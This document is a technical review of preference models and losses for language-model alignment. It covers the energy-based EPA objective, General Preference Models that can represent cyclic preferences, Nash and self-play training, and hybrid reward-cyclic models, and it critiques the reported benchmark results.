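- For any prompt, only finitely many responses have a chance of being the overall favourite.
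- The rewards of these responses are below plus infinity, and every other response has a reward of minus infinity, so it adds nothing to the sum.

Hong and colleagues call these assumptions mild. The first is mild, since the finite set can be as large as one likes. The second is stricter than necessary, because it implies that nobody would choose a response outside the set over one inside it. They acknowledge that other assumptions would also work, as long as the sum is finite. For example, if the 1,000 extra responses each had a reward of −10, they would add only 0.05 to the sum, and A would still have a probability of 66%.

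### Why the best fit is unique

To train a policy with this model, Hong and colleagues replace the true reward with the log-ratio reward $r_\theta$:

$$q_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r_\theta(x,y')}}.$$

There is a proof that the energy-based preference model always has a unique maximum likelihood estimate and that the resulting policy is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective.

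The proof relies on Gibbs' inequality, which states that the KL divergence between two distributions is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. If people's favourites follow the distribution $p$, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log q_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so the total is lowest exactly when $q_\theta = p$. Taking logarithms of both sides of that equation gives

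$$r_\theta(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the difference between the logarithms of the two normalizing sums. This is the slope-1 condition that DPO has to meet. Only one value of $C(x)$ is possible, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

The proof gives the Infinite Preference Model a guarantee that DPO lacks, but it assumes the developer knows how often each response is the overall favourite. A dataset of preference pairs contains far less information than that.

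### The normalizing sum

No one can compute $q_\theta$ directly, because it involves a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. DPO avoids its own intractable sum by subtracting one reward from another, which cancels the sum. The energy-based model compares one response with all the others, so its sum doesn't cancel.

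There is also a problem at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model. Every log-ratio reward is then zero, so every term in the sum is 1. If responses can be of any length, the sum is infinite and $q_\theta$ is not yet a probability distribution. Limiting the length makes the sum finite, but still far too large to compute.

The usual way around a normalizing sum is to estimate its gradient. For an energy-based model, Dai and Du show that each step of maximum likelihood training lowers the energy of the observed data and raises the energy of samples from the model. In terms of rewards, the gradient of the loss for a favourite response $y$ is

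$$-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y) + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y')\big].$$

The second term requires samples from $q_\theta$, which is proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$. A language model can easily produce samples from $\pi_\theta$, but those follow a different distribution. Sampling from $q_\theta$ would require a slow method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches the right distribution through a long series of small random changes. This sampling would have to be repeated throughout training, which offline methods are meant to avoid.

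### Energy discrepancy

Hong and colleagues turn to a method that Schröder, Ou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Energy discrepancy replaces the comparison with all possible responses by a comparison with those that a random perturbation could confuse with the preferred one. Take a preferred response $y$ and perturb it to get $z$, using a rule that produces $z$ from $y$ with probability $p(z \mid y)$. The energy discrepancy of a reward function $r$ is

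$$\mathrm{ED}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid y)} \Big[\log \sum_{y'} p(z \mid y')\, e^{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}\Big].$$

One way to understand the formula is as a guessing game. A player sees only $z$ and must guess which response it came from. A player who believes the rewards $r$ would assign to the original $y$ the probability

$$w(y \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid y)\, e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(z \mid y')\, e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

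The energy discrepancy equals the average of $-\log w(y \mid z)$ plus a term that does not depend on the rewards. Minimizing it therefore makes the player's guesses as good as possible, and by Gibbs' inequality the true rewards achieve the minimum.

If $z$ reveals the original completely, the guess is always right and the rewards make no difference. If $z$ carries no information, every response is a candidate, and the formula becomes the ordinary likelihood with its intractable sum. Schröder and colleagues therefore recommend perturbations that are informative about the original but still leave a lot of uncertainty.

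In the three-response example, minimizing the energy discrepancy is the same as fitting a Bradley-Terry model if the perturbation turns the preferred response into an unordered pair of that response and one of the other two, chosen at random. When $z$ is the pair of A and B, the player has to guess which was preferred, and $w$ is the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ or its complement. Since A is preferred four times as often as B, the fitted gap $r_A - r_B$ is $\ln 4$, as it should be.

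According to Hong and colleagues' theorem, the true rewards are the only minimizer of the energy discrepancy, up to a constant, as long as $z$ leaves some uncertainty about $y$. But the perturbations must also link all the responses to one another, directly or through a chain. Suppose there were a fourth response, D, and the perturbation turned A and B into one item and C and D into another. Some uncertainty would always remain, but the player would never have to choose between the two groups, so any gap in reward between them would give the same energy discrepancy. Similarly, the Bradley-Terry model can determine every gap only if pairwise comparisons link all the responses.

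The sum over $y'$ still includes every response that could have produced $z$. If the perturbation is equally likely to go in either direction, a developer can estimate the sum by drawing $M$ alternatives from $z$. For $N$ preferred responses $y^i$, each with alternatives $y_-^{i,1}, \dots, y_-^{i,M}$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_-^{i,j}) - r_\theta(x,\,y^i)}\Big) - \log M.$$

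The estimation error almost surely vanishes as $N$ and $M$ go to infinity. Since $\log M$ is a constant, training can ignore it.

### The EPA loss

Energy Preference Alignment (EPA) uses this estimate but replaces the perturbation with two kinds of rejected response. Strong negatives are the rejected responses to the same prompt, and weak negatives are responses to other prompts. Call the two sets $S$ and $W$. The loss is

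$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)} + \sum_{y \in S} e^{r_\theta(x,y)} + \sum_{y \in W} e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}\right].$$

The fraction is Luce's rule applied to the chosen response and its negatives. An ordinary preference dataset provides one strong negative per prompt. For weak negatives, Hong and colleagues use the chosen and rejected responses to other prompts, picked at random from the same training batch. This needs no extra labels, because a response to a different prompt is almost certain to be worse than the chosen one.

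Good perturbations are informative and varied. Strong negatives are informative about the chosen response because they are close to it in meaning, and weak negatives add variety.

With one strong negative and no weak ones, the fraction has only two terms in its denominator. It then equals $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))$, and the EPA loss becomes the DPO loss. Adding weak negatives to a single strong one gives

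$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{y \in W} e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)}}\right)\right].$$

On pairwise data, EPA is therefore DPO plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the rewards of the borrowed responses go to minus infinity, the reward that Hong and colleagues assign to unsuitable responses in their second assumption. It grows if the rewards of $y_w$ and $y_l$ fall by the same amount relative to those of the borrowed responses, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The penalty gives no direct information about responses that are neither in the pair nor borrowed.

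### How weak negatives change training

The gradient shows how much influence each negative has. Let $s(y)$ be the share of a negative $y$ in the denominator of the EPA loss, that is, $e^{r_\theta(x,y)}$ divided by the whole denominator. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y \in S \cup W} s(y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

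Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of each negative $y$ in proportion to its share, $s(y)$. With one strong negative and no weak ones, $s(y_l)$ is the probability that the rejected response $y_l$ would be preferred to the chosen one, which is the weight DPO uses.

At the start of training, all log-ratio rewards are zero, so with one strong and two weak negatives, each of the four responses has a share of 1/4. The total weight on the negatives is 3/4, compared with 1/2 in DPO, and two thirds of it falls on the borrowed weak negatives. The reference model already assigns these responses very low probability, but that doesn't reduce their share, because the log-ratio reward measures only the change from the reference model.

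A weak negative loses influence as training lowers its reward. This can be slow because Hong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their main experiments. At that value, halving $e^{r_\theta}$ requires the policy to make a borrowed response about $e^{69}$ times less likely than the reference model does. They describe the weak negatives as a form of regularization that keeps training from accidentally making unsuitable responses more likely.

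Hong and colleagues were motivated partly by experimental results. After DPO training, the log-ratio rewards of borrowed responses were not much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses, although their true rewards must be far lower. Hong and colleagues also tested the slope-1 condition directly on 500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. They treated these scores as the true rewards and compared them with the log-ratio rewards of the trained policies.

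| Training method | Average correlation with GPT-4's scores | Average squared error from a line of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 5.78 |
| EPA, one strong and two weak negatives | 0.58 | 5.26 |
| EPA, three strong and two weak negatives | 0.58 | 5.01 |

EPA came closer than DPO to satisfying the condition on both measures, but neither method came very close. The errors are sums over four responses, so the typical error per response is about 1.2 points for DPO and 1.1 for EPA. The correlation is the more meaningful measure, because a line of slope 1 makes sense only if one point on GPT-4's scale equals one unit of reward, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Each figure comes from a single training run.

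Weak negatives need no labels, but they add computation. The policy and the reference model both have to calculate the probability of each borrowed response as an answer to the new prompt, so adding two weak negatives doubles the number of responses to process from two to four. Hong and colleagues call the extra computation and memory a major handicap.

### What the final version no longer claims

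The abstract of the first version, from 2024, stated that EPA's approximation error would "almost surely vanish" with enough negatives. Hong and colleagues dropped this claim from the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. There, they describe EPA as an objective adapted from earlier work to show that the energy-based model is useful in practice. Both abstracts say that the energy-based model always has a unique maximum likelihood estimate and that EPA consistently beats DPO.

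The theorem about vanishing error requires the positive examples to be people's overall favourites, but a chosen response has beaten only the alternatives that an annotator saw. Suppose annotators compare random pairs from three responses, A, B and C. A would supply 53% of the chosen responses and B and C 23% each, but their probabilities of being the overall favourite are 67%, 17% and 17%. Hong and colleagues correctly reply that only finitely many responses could be better than the chosen one, while infinitely many are worse, but this doesn't correct the proportions. Treating chosen responses as overall favourites should be more accurate for UltraFeedback, where the chosen response is the best of four.

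The theorem also requires the negatives to come from a symmetric perturbation of the preferred response. EPA instead takes its weak negatives from other prompts, without regard to the preferred response. Hong and colleagues note that this requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so other ways of choosing negatives may also work. Even in the first version, they described EPA as "just an empirical attempt" to approximate the maximum likelihood estimate. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies to the Infinite Preference Model, and to EPA only as far as the approximation holds.

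### Noise contrastive methods

EPA resembles an older technique for fitting energy-based models, noise contrastive estimation. In its ranking form, a developer mixes one real example with $K$ samples from a known noise distribution $p_n$, and the model has to identify the real one. Dai and Du show that the right score for each candidate is $-E(y) - \log p_n(y)$. The normalizing constant cancels, and the method recovers the correct energies given enough data.

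The correction $-\log p_n(y)$ prevents a response from being treated as bad merely because the noise distribution produces it often. Suppose people like B and C equally, and the noise distribution produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Without the correction, the fitted reward of B would be $\ln 2$ lower than that of C. EPA has no such correction, and doesn't need one for strong negatives from labelled comparisons, since any of the responses in the comparison could have won. But Hong and colleagues also suggest generating additional strong negatives with a language model. If a developer assumes that these lose, responses that the model writes often will get rewards that are too low.

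Chen, He, Su and Zhu applied noise contrastive estimation to alignment in 2024 with two methods, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and InfoNCA. According to Hong and colleagues, both use an energy-based model of the optimal policy, whereas EPA uses an energy-based model of people's preferences. The formulas can still be almost identical. If the noise distribution is the reference model and the developer wants to fit the policy, the corrected score is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is the log-ratio reward with $\beta = 1$. The same loss then has two interpretations, depending on where the positive examples come from. In the three-response example, A should make up 80% of the positive examples if they come from the optimal policy, and 67% if they are people's overall favourites.

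Hong and colleagues treat InfoNCA as EPA without weak negatives and report that it performs worse than EPA. NCA uses the binary form of noise contrastive estimation, in which a classifier labels one response at a time as real or noise. Its loss depends on the log-ratio of each response separately, so it can penalize a fall in the chosen response's probability even if the rejected response's probability falls further. The DPO and InfoNCA losses depend only on the differences between log-ratios.

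All of these methods depend on the choice of negatives. Dai and Du recommend noise that is close to the real data, because a model learns little from noise it can easily spot. This suggests that borrowed responses alone would work poorly as negatives, and Hong and colleagues did get weak results without strong negatives. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, use the hardest negatives instead. They too write preference training as maximum likelihood with an unknown normalizing constant, which they estimate with samples that then serve as rejected responses. Their method, MC-PO, selects the samples that the current policy has most difficulty distinguishing from the preferred response, and it beat existing methods on popular alignment benchmarks.

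Contrastive divergence, the technique behind MC-PO, traditionally starts from real data and makes only a few random changes. Dai and Du note that it therefore rarely reaches, or corrects, implausible items that are far from the data but have wrongly been given a low energy by the model. Weak negatives crudely check those distant regions, so hard and weak negatives may complement each other.

### Energy-based models of the policy

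Before Hong and colleagues, alignment researchers generally used energy-based models to describe the text that a language model should produce. In Distributional Policy Gradients (Parshakova et al., 2019), the developer specifies a target distribution in advance through an energy function and trains the policy to match it. The energy function is fixed and is not fitted to preference data. Deng and colleagues fitted an energy-based model by noise contrastive estimation in 2020, but it also describes the distribution of text that the policy should produce.

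The optimal policy of KL-regularized training is also an energy-based model. Dai and Du classify it as a residual one, meaning that it multiplies a base distribution, here the reference model, by the exponential of the negative energy. Using an energy-based model therefore doesn't by itself distinguish EPA from DPO, whose target policy has the same form. Hong and colleagues add an energy-based model of the choices people make. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes another method, which applies the energy to the possible reward values of a single response.

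## The case for preference models without a single reward score

The Bradley-Terry model and the Infinite Preference Model both give each response one reward, so they put all the responses to a prompt in a single order. The majority preferences of some groups don't fit any such order. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe three people who rank three responses from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

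Each person is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce. A developer can still fit the Bradley-Terry model to everyone's labels, but it would then predict an even split where the real majority is two thirds. Zeng and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the model wastes data because it would be valid here for only one person's choices at a time. A model that predicts each comparison directly can represent such cycles, though how common they are is disputed.

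### Reading both responses at once

The simplest pairwise model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses as one text and outputs the probability that the first response is preferred. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. One adds a classifier to the language model. The other prompts the language model to act as an expert rater of summaries and answer 1 or 2 to identify the better one. Neither design requires the responses to fit a single ranking.

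A preference model that compares two responses directly, without scoring each one separately, can give a different result when their order changes. A language model processes text from left to right, so it takes the first response into account when reading the second, but not the reverse. It might give A a 70% chance of being preferred to B when A comes first, but only 60% when A comes second. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output still depends heavily on the order. A developer can run each pair in both orders and average the results, but this doubles the computation.

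The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of responses, since $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Picking the best of 500 responses, as Sun and colleagues did in their experiments, takes 500 runs of a reward model. Comparing every pair would take 124,750 runs of a pairwise model, or twice that if each pair is run in both orders.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues avoid both costs with the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response separately but gives it a vector instead of a single reward. A formula then combines two vectors into a score for the pair. The score is the log-odds that A beats B,

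$$s(A \succ B) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)},$$

so the probability is $\sigma(s)$. In the Bradley-Terry model, $s$ is the difference between two rewards. In the simplest GPM, A has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$, B has $(b_1, b_2)$, and

$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities of A beating B and B beating A therefore add up to 1. If the second number in every vector is 1, the score becomes $a_1 - b_1$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

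Zhang and colleagues give every vector a length of 1, so the vectors lie on a circle. The score is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. A response beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to the rest. Responses in a narrow arc have a clear order, much as in the Bradley-Terry model, but responses spread around the whole circle can form a cycle.

Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart show how this works. Let A be $(1, 0)$, B be $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C be $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Then

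$$s(A \succ B) = 1 \times 0.87 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.87,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.87 for B over C and for C over A. Each response beats the next with probability $\sigma(0.87) \approx 0.70$. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two probabilities would have to add the two gaps, and would predict that A beats C 85% of the time. In the cycle, A beats C only 30% of the time.

These probabilities hold if the score goes into the logistic function unchanged. Multiplying the score by 0.8 first would give each response a two-thirds chance of beating the next, as in the example of the three people. Zhang and colleagues divided scores by 0.1 in training, which would turn 0.87 into 8.7 and make each win almost certain.

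The full model uses vectors of $2k$ numbers, which form $k$ planes. It applies the formula in each plane and adds the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes can capture different aspects of quality, such as correctness or style. Two small output layers on a language model produce the vectors and the weights, so comparing $K$ responses takes only $K$ runs of the language model and a little arithmetic.

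They also prove that a GPM with enough dimensions can match any set of pairwise log-odds. However, the number of dimensions in the proof grows with the number of responses, and the models in their experiments had between two and eight. A GPM that small can only approximate some sets of log-odds.

### Accuracy on cyclic and ordinary comparisons

To test the GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, which cover instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty and B beat C on helpfulness. This gave four small datasets of 216 to 363 examples. With Gemma-2B-it as the base model, the GPM predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0%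 and 62.9% correctly.

A single ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the maximum for any model with one reward per response. The experiment confirms that a GPM can learn cycles from data, but not that people's preferences contain them, since the researchers produced these cycles by switching criteria.

Zhang and colleagues then trained both models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better. With Gemma-2B-it, the best GPM scored 82.29% on average and the Bradley-Terry model 74.85%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 91.90% and 90.56%. GPM's gain with Llama came from the two chat categories, and the Bradley-Terry model was slightly better on safety and reasoning.

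The large gap on the smaller model appears to come mostly from a weak baseline. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same kinds of model again in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

| Model on Gemma-2B-it | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| GPM, two dimensions | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| GPM, four dimensions | 80.43 | 80.79 |

The GPM's scores hardly changed, but the Bradley-Terry model's rose by almost five points, which cut the GPM's lead to 1.2 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lead was 0.7 points. RewardBench also tests each pair in isolation, so even a real lead may not come from the GPM's ability to represent cyclic preferences.

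A more flexible model can also learn mistakes. A Bradley-Terry model fits the six possible comparisons among four responses with only three independent reward gaps, so correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. A model that can set all six log-odds freely can reproduce every error. Suppose annotators agree on the order of three responses but mislabel each pair 10% of the time. Labeling errors alone will then produce a cycle in about 9% of such triples.

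Neither group varied the share of wrong labels to measure this effect. It does not seem severe for GPMs with a few dimensions, since the GPM did at least as well as the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, which uses pairs outside its training data. More dimensions did not always help. On Gemma-2B-it, accuracy peaked with six dimensions and fell to 81.00% with eight.

### What to optimize when there is no reward

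Without rewards, how good a response is depends on what it competes against. Suppose the competitor is another policy, $\mu$. The win rate of a response $y$ against it is

$$P(y \succ \mu \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The win rate against a fixed opponent is a single number for each response, so it can replace the reward in the KL-regularized objective. IPO (Azar et al., 2023) uses it this way. When preferences form a cycle, though, the best response depends on the opponent. In the three-vector example, B has the highest win rate against a policy that nearly always outputs C, while C has the highest win rate against one that nearly always outputs A.

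Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the opponent adapt. It treats training as a game between two policies:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Both players face the same game, so they have the same policy at equilibrium. Without the KL penalties, this policy would win at least half the time against any opponent.

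If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy without penalties always writes that response. In the cycle of A, B and C, it writes each response a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose to C 70% of the time, but every response wins half the time against the even mixture.

A developer who wants one dependable answer may not want a mixed policy. Each user sees a single response, and whichever it is, 70% of people would prefer one of the others. Always giving the same response would not fix this, because it follows from the preferences themselves. Mixing only ensures that no rival policy would be preferred more than half the time.

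In the procedure Zeng and colleagues describe, the developer first fits a pairwise preference model to a fixed dataset by maximum likelihood. The developer then samples responses from two policies, compares them using the preference model, and updates both policies. In the original experiments on summarization, a model trained this way had a win rate of 59.8% against the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zeng and colleagues say the method's drawback is that it is harder to optimize, since each policy keeps changing in response to the other and the two may not converge unless the updates are cautious.

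### Self-play

The game has a solution much like that of the usual objective. The equilibrium policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\beta},$$

where the win rate against $\pi^*$ has replaced the reward. The policy now appears on both sides of the equation. DPO's subtraction would still remove $Z(x)$, but it would leave win rates against $\pi^*$, which a dataset of old comparisons doesn't contain.

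Self-play methods approach the equilibrium in rounds. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the current policy $\pi_t$ writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares them to estimate each response's win rate. The next policy is then trained by squared error to satisfy

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\Big(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big),$$

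where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Responses that win more than half their comparisons become more likely. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), that uses the average log-odds score instead of the win rate. Win rates cannot exceed 1, so SPPO barely distinguishes winning 99% of the time from winning 99.9%, but GPO does.

Zhang and colleagues prove that GPO approaches an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The theorem applies to the average of the policies from those rounds, but developers normally deploy the last one. This difference matters when preferences form a cycle. If the policy produces A too often, C wins more and becomes more common, which then favours B, and so on. In the three-vector example, each exact update moves the policy slightly further from the even mixture, and only the average over many rounds approaches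 it. To deploy the average, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each prompt.

The methods differ in how far they can rely on fixed data.

| Method | Opponent | New responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | A fixed policy | None |
| SPPO and GPO | The current policy, updated each round | A new batch each round |
| Nash learning from human feedback | A second policy in training | Throughout training |

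Any of these preference models can learn from a fixed dataset, but finding the equilibrium is different because the policy's opponents change as it improves. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) calls GPO "offline and iterative" because each round trains on a batch the developer has already collected. But a developer who cannot generate new responses has to stop after one round, which trains the policy against a fixed opponent.

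### Results after training with a GPM

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and GPO. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. These are the results after three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

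| Preference model and training | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 42.12 | 40.01 | 2,136 |
| 2B GPM, SPPO | 45.61 | 36.06 | 2,498 |
| 2B Bradley-Terry, GPO | 44.20 | 42.21 | 2,151 |
| 2B GPM, GPO | 48.25 | 37.74 | 2,582 |
| 8B Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.92 | 42.55 | 1,948 |
| 8B GPM, SPPO | 41.64 | 39.45 | 2,385 |
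| 8B Bradley-Terry, GPO | 38.56 | 40.37 | 1,969 |
| 8B GPM, GPO | 41.54 | 38.98 | 3,249 |

In all four comparisons, the GPM gave a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better at recognizing the value of comprehensive answers. The results fit at least as well with a policy that learned to write longer answers because the judge, the preference model or both favoured them. The policy with the longest answers also did badly on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, scoring 7.54 out of 10 compared with 8.03 for the untrained model. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted GPO for length, the length-controlled win rates after one round of training were almost identical, at 45.55% for the GPM and 45.51% for the Bradley-Terry model.

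Umer and colleagues got much better results from a GPM by changing how training uses it. In their online method, the policy generates eight responses to a prompt, and the GPM scores each against the others in three separate planes. Training puts the scores from each plane on the same scale before adding them, so a policy can't score well just by exaggerating one quality. A controller reduces the weight of any plane that begins to dominate. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% with answers averaging 1,600 tokens. A standard online method with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size reached 41.92% with answers averaging 1,893 tokens.

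Training with a GPM therefore doesn't inevitably produce long answers. When Umer and colleagues scaled all the planes together instead of separately, the win rate fell by about four points and the average length rose to 2,104 tokens. Representing cycles probably explains little of the improvement. With only one plane, which is enough to represent the cycle of A, B and C, the win rate was 44.21%. Most of the gain came from adding planes and balancing them. The experiments used one base policy and one set of preference data. The method also generates new responses at every step, so a developer with only fixed data can't use it.

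### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang and colleagues object that a GPM has to use the same vectors to represent both cycles and the fact that some responses are simply better. Suppose a response D beats A, B and C, which form a cycle among themselves. A single plane can't represent this, because the three vectors in the cycle have to surround the centre of the circle, but D can only beat responses within half a turn of it in one direction. Four dimensions are enough here, with one plane for the cycle and another to rank D above the other three.

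Huang and colleagues argue that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles prevent the model from also representing a dominant response. The example in their proof doesn't establish this, because it copies a simple cycle into every plane when one plane would be enough. But the claim is true if the model has to match exact scores and the cyclic pattern is complex enough to need every plane.

Their solution uses a game theory result that any skew-symmetric set of scores splits uniquely into a ranking part and a cyclic part. The ranking part gives each response a reward equal to its average score against all responses, including the score of 0 against itself. The cyclic part is what remains. If the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C, the average scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

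| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. The overall preferences still form a ranking, since most people prefer A to both B and C, and B to C. But the Bradley-Terry model can't fit them exactly, because reward gaps of 2 between A and B and 2 between B and C would imply log-odds of 4 for A over C, which is too high. A model with a cyclic part can therefore be more accurate even when there is a clear ranking.

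The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) learns the two parts together by adding a Bradley-Terry reward difference to a GPM score:

$$s(A \succ B) = r_A - r_B + s_{\text{GPM}}(A \succ B).$$

The GPM score is bounded, so a response with a high enough reward can rank above every response in a cycle. The theory requires the GPM vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about $(0.13, -0.51)$, so the cyclic part had captured some of the ranking that belongs in the reward.

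On artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, HRC learned to recognize the dominant response sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and finished with higher accuracy. Its advantage on ordinary preferences was smaller. On RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four responses, HRC with Gemma-2B-it scored 57.63%, against 56.40% for the best GPM and 55.93% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 70.95%, 70.08% and 70.10%, respectively. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because removing HRC's limit on vector length, which had been added to improve the model, raised its score with Llama by 0.58 points.

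Huang and colleagues also changed the self-play training. Their method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), begins with the ranking part and gradually adds the cyclic part. In round $t$, the score is

$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\, s_{\text{ranking}} + \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\, s_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy for three rounds with $\lambda = 1$. The table gives the final win rates, which are length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.0. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts. The labels 2B and 8B give the size of the preference model.

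| Preference model and training | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

HRC with DSPPO scored highest in every column. It beat Bradley-Terry by a clear margin with the smaller preference model and by about one point with the larger one. On MT-Bench with the larger preference model, however, it scored 7.86, below Bradley-Terry's 7.99. When Huang and colleagues used the smaller preference models to train a stronger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, DSPPO reached 52.20% on AlpacaEval and Bradley-Terry with SPPO reached 48.79%.

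The cyclic part played a limited role in these gains. With $\lambda = 1$, its weight is zero in the first round, so that round uses only a reward score. By the third and last round, its weight is 0.42, against 1.58 for the ranking part. Setting $\lambda = -1$ reverses the schedule, so that training begins with the cyclic part alone. This reduced the AlpacaEval win rate with the larger preference model from 41.90% to 38.66%, which is below the win rate with a plain Bradley-Terry model.

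## Changing the link, the margin or the kind of label

A developer can keep one score per response and still change how scores become choices. The link, the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability, could have another shape. The loss could require the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. Or annotators could record more than which response won.

Some of these changes produce a new preference model, which gives different choice probabilities for the same rewards. Others only reshape the training loss. To tell them apart, write the loss on a pair as $f(u)$, where $u$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss comes from a preference model if $e^{-f(u)}$ is the probability of the observed choice. One of the two responses has to win, so

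$$e^{-f(u)} + e^{-f(-u)} = 1.$$

DPO's loss, $-\log \sigma(u)$, passes this test, and so would a loss built on Thurstone's curve. Many popular alternatives fail it, so their scores need a different interpretation.

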